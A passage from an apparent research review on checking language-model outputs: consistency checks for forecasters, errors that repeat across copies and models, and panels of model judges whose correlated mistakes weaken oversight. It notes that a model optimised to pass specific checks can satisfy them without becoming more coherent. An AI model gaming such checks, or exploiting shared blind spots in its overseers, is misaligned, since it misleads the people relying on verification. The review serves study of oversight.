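| Bayes' rule for two related events | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a separate test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was worse. A reader can recognise that error without knowing which suspects should have received bail.

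One of their experiments shows how a shared context can improve a consistency score. They told the models to write out the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The model improved on one check, with no sign that its forecasts had become more coherent overall.

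Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked each question separately and extended the method to ten checks. They treat a set of forecasts as betting odds and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a forecast p that an event will happen and q that it won't, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

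The profit is zero when p and q, the forecasts for two opposite events, add up to 1. A check fails if the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% would allow. This tolerance leaves room for small random changes, but OpenAI's o1-mini still failed 58% of the checks on opposites for questions from prediction markets.

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The sample of forecasters was small, and stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

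A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording, and a check on whether evidence changes a forecast correctly. But it fails the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecaster answers 0.5. A verifier should therefore include relations that a simple pattern of answers cannot satisfy.

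Even a good check loses value once a system aims to pass it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other checks reliably improved. The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models that were not trying to pass the checks, so they are weak evidence about a prover that is trying to pass.

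### Mistakes that copies repeat

Fully separate contexts stop copies from coordinating, but not from making the same honest mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On a science question set, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, while other errors became much rarer.

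A method that looks for disagreement among a model's answers detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors, partly because these are defined as errors on which the answers never disagree. But a verifier who relies on agreement between copies has the same difficulty detecting them.

Using a different model can help catch self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also trained error detectors on the internal states of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding these detectors improved detection of self-consistent errors in every combination of model and question set they tested.

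### Mistakes that different models share

Other studies found much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 9.6%, because multiple choice gives models fewer ways to be wrong than open questions do, and because they leave out cases in which only one model erred.

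In both sets, models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did accurate models with different makers and designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A verifier can't use two models' names to tell how independent they are.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The measure is (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − c<sub>exp</sub>), where c<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree, weighted by the probabilities they give each option, and c<sub>exp</sub> is how often independent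 models with the same accuracies would agree.

When nine models graded free-text answers without an answer key, they also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

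The formula for the effective number of checks also applies to panels of model judges, where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors on the same items. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops.

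| Panel | Judges | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: many prompts and several families | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

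When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The mixed panel in the last row had the highest effective number, because the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Yet its majority chose the better response 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models, so greater independence doesn't help much if the judges are often wrong.

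Some of this correlation may come from faulty answer keys. If three judges are each wrong on an independent 5% of items, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong, the judges will appear to be 91% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.4, because each wrong label makes all the correct judges look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels barely affected ρ for their ten small-model judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own. Faulty labels may also explain some of the agreement reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). In 82 of 83 cases where its decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong according to the label, the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's.

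Even with perfect labels, comparing answers would miss some errors. Liu calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. If four models are each right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.3, they are all wrong on about 1.2% of questions under the beta-binomial model, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The floor is lower than 1.2% if their wrong answers differ. If each mistaken model has a 50% chance of making the most common mistake, all four make it on about 0.07% of questions.

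The measured floor varied widely with the type of question. Liu's panels never agreed on a wrong answer to any of the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. They did so on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. A verifier can make shared mistakes easier to detect by asking for a specific number or name instead of offering a list of options, unless the models have all learned the same wrong answer.
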